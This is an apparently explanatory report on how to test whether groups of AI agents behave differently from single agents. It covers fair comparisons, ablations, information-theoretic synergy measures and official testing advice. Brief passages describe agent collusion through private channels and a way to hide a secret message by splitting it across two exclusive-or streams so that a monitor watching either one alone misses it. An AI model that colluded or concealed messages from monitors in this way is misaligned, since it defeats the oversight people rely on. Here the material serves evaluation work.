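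Critics doubt that this could happen if each AI system really served its user. Paul Christiano made this objection to Critch, and Greenblatt later made it to Kulveit and colleagues. People with loyal and very capable AI advisers could learn where events were heading and use those advisers to negotiate limits. They could also own the automated companies and live on the profits after their wages disappeared. On this view, a disaster like the one Critch describes would mean that the individual systems were not aligned.

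The objection is strongest where people can make binding agreements. Without one, a loyal adviser to either seller in the prisoner's dilemma would recommend the low price, even though it could explain why this leaves both sellers worse off. Better advice helps only if the sellers can commit to an agreement, and on a larger scale that usually requires a government able to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure as companies, while their critics expect people to act before that happens. Neither side has measured how quickly institutions that depend less on people are gaining ground, or whether changes in the law could keep pace.

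## How to test whether a system has a tendency its parts lack

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not measure how much the group had changed its members, because they had no transcripts from similar agents that never found the message board. Evaluators designing an experiment can include such a comparison, but few do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on the security of agent groups, counts only six evaluations that compare a group with a single-participant version.

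According to the survey, interaction may leave a failure unchanged, make it worse or cause it. A failure can also require more than one participant, as collusion does. An evaluator who studies collusion therefore has to keep the group and change the relationship between its members, for example by closing a private channel. For most other tendencies, testing a single agent is the natural starting point.

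### A fair comparison

An evaluator can set up the comparison in five steps:

1. Run the single agent and the group on the same model with the same settings.
2. Give both the same total amount of computation.
3. Give both the same information, including the goals, the safety instructions and a description of the roles.
4. Count refusals separately from harmful and harmless results.
5. Repeat the experiment many times, and count each run of the group as one observation.

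A comparison between two groups of agents can be hard to interpret if one group used more computation. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working in parallel without contact found 21. But 一水 (2026) points out in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* that the two groups used different amounts of computation and did not search equally widely. The totals therefore don't show how much the forum helped. The overlap is more informative. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the agents with the forum missed 9 of the 21 that the others found.

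One way to equalise computation is to run as many independent copies as the group has members and pool their answers. This also separates the effect of pooling from the effect of interaction. If a model chooses option A 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among five independent copies chooses it about 68 percent of the time. If five interacting agents also chose A 68 percent of the time, that would be no evidence that interaction had changed anything.

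A comparison can also mislead if the team and the single agent get different instructions. Some of the repairs Srinivasan and colleagues tried on their teams told agents to care about safety, which might improve a single agent as well. They therefore tested single agents with and without two extra sentences about responsibility for safety, and judged each repair by whether it brought the team's results between those two. They compared the worst tenth of runs as well as the average, because a team can match a single agent on average and still fail badly more often.

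A team can cause more harm than a single agent just because it refuses fewer tasks. Suppose a single agent refuses 40 percent of tasks and causes harm in 10 percent of those it accepts, while a team accepts every task and causes harm in 10 percent. The single agent causes harm in 6 percent of all tasks and the team in 10 percent, even though their harm rates on accepted tasks are equal. The team's users still face more harm, but the remedy is to restore the team's ability to refuse tasks rather than change how it carries them out.

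The number of runs determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a single agent cuts corners in 50 percent of runs and a team does so in 60 percent, an evaluator needs about 390 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With 30 runs of each, the difference would have to be about 34 percentage points for the same chance. Srinivasan and colleagues typically used about 30 runs, which is enough to detect their largest gaps. Their graded scores also gave more information per run than a yes-or-no result would.

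### Changing one thing at a time

Once the comparison shows a difference, the evaluator can look for its cause by changing one feature of the group and keeping the others fixed.

| Feature | What to change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | The number of agents, including the number planned for real use | Whether the tendency grows, disappears or reverses in larger groups |
| Conformity | How many other answers each agent sees | Whether agents follow one another or share a preference |
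| Mix of models | The model behind one agent at a time | Whether the tendency comes from one model |
| Who sees whom | The links between agents, or the order in which they act | Whether the arrangement favours one outcome |

The order of a system's parts can have a large effect on its own. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the arrangement of agents affects safety and fairness, reports that reordering a chain of agents running on a small Llama model changed its approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. It concludes that evaluators should report the spread of results across orders instead of a single figure. This is good advice for any system whose order can change in use. If the order is fixed, the result for that order matters most.

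Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on two changes together. For example, the safety document that Srinivasan and colleagues tested helped only a little and inconsistently without a safety lead. To detect these effects, an evaluator needs to test four versions of the system, with neither change, each change alone, and both. Shen and colleagues' interaction term measures the same kind of effect for the combination of a new model and a team.

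Testing every combination of five group sizes, three levels of conformity, four mixes of models and three networks would take 70,200 runs, with 390 runs for each of the 180 combinations. Testing one standard version and versions that each differ from it in a single feature requires 12 versions and 4,680 runs. A reasonable compromise is to change features one at a time and then test the few combinations that seem most likely to matter.

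### Predicting the group from its parts

A difference between a group and a single agent may be exactly what the agents' known behaviour implies. To find out, an evaluator can predict the group's result before running it:

1. Record how each component responds to many inputs, including messages and histories like those it would meet in the group.
2. Write down the rule that combines the components.
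3. Calculate or simulate what the group should do.
4. Run the real group on new cases and subtract the prediction from the result.

The remainder is called the residual. The table shows how it might shrink for a group of five agents that chooses option A in 90 percent of runs. All the figures are invented except the 68 percent, which follows from the voting rule.

| What the prediction uses | Prediction | Residual |
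|---|---|---|
| One agent's answers when alone | 60% | 30 points |
| Those answers and the voting rule | 68% | 22 points |
| Those, plus agents' responses to one another's answers | 88% | 2 points |

Voting accounts for 8 of the 30 points and the agents' responses to one another for 20. The last 2 points could be due to chance. A large unexplained remainder would mean that the evaluator had missed something about the agents or their connections, and it would be the part of the result most worth investigating.

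This group could still be harmful despite its small residual, since it chooses A 90 percent of the time. But the small residual lets the evaluator predict what similar groups will do without running all of them. Flint and colleagues could do this for the naming game, where their simulations closely matched groups of live models.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Some researchers use information theory to ask whether a whole contains something that its parts lack. The theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a result that never varies has none. In general, the uncertainty of an outcome *Y* is

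$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

The information that a source *X* gives about *Y* is the amount by which learning *X* reduces this uncertainty on average:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Exclusive-or is a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

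If both inputs are fair coin tosses, someone who sees only one can't predict the output better than chance, because the other is equally likely to make it either value. Each input alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the output. Together they determine it, so they give 1 bit. Information available only from several sources taken together is called synergistic.

Information is redundant if more than one source provides it and unique if only one does. If both inputs were copies of the output, they would provide the same 1 bit of redundant information. If only the first were a copy and the second were an unrelated coin toss, the first would provide 1 bit of unique information.

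Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information from two sources into redundant information *R*, unique information *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, and synergistic information *S*:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R+U_1+U_2+S$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R+U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R+U_2$$

An evaluator can calculate the left-hand sides from data, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. One of the unknowns needs a separate definition, and researchers disagree about which to use. One common definition sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y*) and *I*(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*).

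The choice of definition affects the amount of synergy even in simple cases. Suppose the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each input alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the output, and both together give 0.81. Under the common definition, the redundancy is 0.31 bits and the synergy is 0.5. Another definition counts only the information someone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone, which makes the synergy 0.31 bits. Both figures are correct under their definitions, so an amount of synergy means little without the definition used to calculate it.

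### A test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This is more precise than calling a team "more than the sum of its parts" whenever it scores well, since a team can outperform a single agent just by having more attempts.

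For groups that act over time, they describe a practical score, *Ψ*. Let *V* be some measure of the whole group in the present round, such as its total error, and let *V′* be the same measure a fixed number of rounds later. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>n</sub>* be what each of the *n* agents does in the present round. The score compares how well *V* predicts *V′* with how well the separate agents predict it:

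$$\Psi = I(V;V') - \left[I(X_1;V') + I(X_2;V') + \cdots + I(X_n;V')\right]$$

Suppose two agents each output 0 or 1 at random in every round, but in half of all runs their outputs always match and in the other half they always differ. If you know whether the outputs match in this round, you can predict whether they will match in the next, which gives you 1 bit of information. Neither agent's output alone helps you predict this, so *Ψ* is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A score above zero is a sign of synergy.

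A score below zero is inconclusive, because redundancy can hide synergy. Suppose ten agents each show a colour and a number, 0 or 1. All ten show the same colour throughout a run, red or blue with equal probability. The numbers are random, except that their sum is always odd in half of all runs and always even in the rest. If *V* consists of the colour and whether the sum is odd, its present value gives 2 bits of information about its future value. One of those bits is synergistic, because working out whether the sum is odd requires all ten numbers. But each agent's colour also gives 1 bit of information about *V*'s future, and the formula subtracts that bit once for each agent, so *Ψ* is 2 − 10 = −8.

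The full decomposition avoids this problem, but it grows too quickly to use on most groups. It has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable from about six sources. Evaluators can instead use a summary such as *Ψ*, or look at pairs or triplets of agents, which misses synergy that needs more agents.

Short records also make estimates of information too high, because chance patterns look like real ones. So an evaluator has to compare the score with scores from shuffled data, since shuffling breaks any real connection between the agents. Even a reliable score shows only that the synergy exists. To find out what causes it, the evaluator has to randomly vary something, such as the agents' instructions.

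### Ten agents guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran such an experiment with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten proposals had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate and did not know the size of their group.

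Identical agents do badly at this game. If the total is 4 too low and all ten raise their numbers by 1, the total becomes 6 too high. If they all then lower their numbers by 1, it returns to 4 too low. The group can reach the target only if some agents react differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The table shows two of the results, with the probability of getting evidence at least that strong by chance.

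| Instructions | *Ψ* above zero | Three agents jointly predict the group's next error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Strong evidence (below 0.001) | No evidence (0.97) |
| Personas | Strong evidence (below 0.001) | No evidence (0.85) |
| Personas and thinking about others | Modest evidence (0.02) | Strong evidence (below 0.001) |

Riedl concludes that all the groups showed synergy, but that only those told to think about others acted as a coordinated unit. In those groups, a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted, so the coordination came mostly from agents changing their behaviour together. This may explain why those groups had the weakest evidence on *Ψ*, since the score penalises information that agents share.

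The evidence for synergy depends on pooling many groups. Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups had a *Ψ* significantly above that of shuffled data at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce. Pooling can reveal a slight effect that many groups share, but it can also magnify a slight flaw in the comparison that recurs in every group. Riedl repeated the analysis with several other estimates and corrections, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

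The instructions did not significantly change how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to succeed more often. This makes sense because agents in this game must pursue the same total while reacting differently to the feedback. Riedl does not claim that the groups outperform a single agent, which could find the number by repeatedly halving the range.

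### Synergy has no direction

Synergy is an amount of information, whereas a directional tendency favours one outcome over another. A system can have either without the other.

The naming game is an example of bias without synergy. Once a group has settled on a letter, any agent's answer reveals everyone's, so the answers are entirely redundant. Riedl and Rosas point out more generally that perfectly synchronised clones can provide only redundant information. The groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the final letter, and a single agent's answer removes all of it. The Llama groups had a much stronger bias and settled on M every time. Their final letter has no uncertainty, so every information measure applied to it is zero, and a test for synergy would miss the strongest possible bias.

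When an exclusive-or has two fair inputs, all the information about its output is synergistic, but the output is 1 exactly half the time. If each input is 1 in 60 percent of cases, the output is 1 in only 48 percent, a slight lean in the opposite direction. A system with synergy can therefore be neutral or have the reverse of its parts' tendency, and an evaluator can't determine which by measuring synergy.

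An evaluator who wants to find a bias should count outcomes. Information decomposition instead helps determine whether someone watching the agents separately could see a harmful outcome coming. Suppose one agent sends a random string of bits and another sends the same string combined with a secret message by exclusive-or. Each string alone looks random and reveals nothing about the message, but a monitor that reads both can recover it.

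Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures are often enough. They see the decomposition mainly as a way to state what those measures capture, not as a replacement for them. This position is easier to defend than a claim to have a general test for emergence, because the results depend heavily on the chosen parts, time step and definition of redundancy.

### Current practice and official advice

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Some cards now include tests of several agents working together, but these can be tests of capability. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a multi-agent score of 86.57 percent on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists coordinating multiple agents among the capabilities tested. Neither test shows whether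 a team is more biased or less careful than one agent.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 may go further, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, lists "The Anti-Swarm" among its alignment topics. Anthropic has also studied groups of agents in the experiments on shared code, markets and overloaded systems described earlier, which are not part of its system cards. It warns that harmless quirks of individual agents might compound into unwanted results.

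Governments have begun to give advice as well. The Australian government commissioned Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, to set out how organisations can manage groups of agents. They cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which finds that interactions between agents add to the risks of using them. Their own advice is to test the assembled system, with the agents arranged as they will be in use:

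1. Start in an isolated environment with few agents and a limited set of actions.
2. Let the agents interact over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop.
3. Introduce faults on purpose, such as a missing agent, a delayed reply or a corrupted message, and measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.
4. Add agents and actions gradually as confidence grows.

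Reid and colleagues also warn against relying on a language model to judge the results if it is likely to make the same mistakes as the agents. They suggest that when agents belong to different companies, contracts should require joint tests in a shared environment, because no single company can inspect the whole system.

This advice is sensible but leaves much to the evaluator's judgment. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no established standards exist for such tests and that it can be hard to decide where a system ends. Agents also adapt to one another, so a result may not hold for long. Most existing tests use simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what evaluators measure and what happens in use.

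### Whether testing the group is worth the cost

Testing a group of agents takes much more computation than testing a single agent. Each run takes more, and because a group's results vary, the test needs many runs. Reid and colleagues warn that the amount of computation can become prohibitive, since the number of possible states multiplies with every agent added.

Single-agent tests are arguably enough for many current systems. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. When they did, one agent often handed the whole task to another, so only one was active at a time. An evaluator can test each agent in such a system on the inputs it will receive from the one before, which leaves few effects of interaction to discover.

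The case is much weaker for teams that divide a task or respond to one another repeatedly. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot use single-agent tests to forecast how a team on the same model will behave. They did not try to predict the teams' behavior from a complete record of the agents' responses, so their experiments do not show that such a forecast is impossible. But nobody has such a record for agents that write code and exchange ordinary sentences.

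An evaluator with a limited budget can start by testing the components on the kinds of messages they would receive in the group. The evaluator can then predict the group's behaviour and check the predictions by running the real group in a few very different arrangements. If the predictions hold, the evaluator can rely on them for the arrangements in between. If they are wrong, the remaining budget should go to testing the group itself, especially where a failure would do serious harm.

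Even hundreds of test runs give limited assurance about rare accidents. A group that causes no accidents in 300 runs could still cause one in every 100 runs on average, because a group with that accident rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without one. Testers also have to repeat the tests when the model changes, because the difference between a single agent and a team can vary widely between models.
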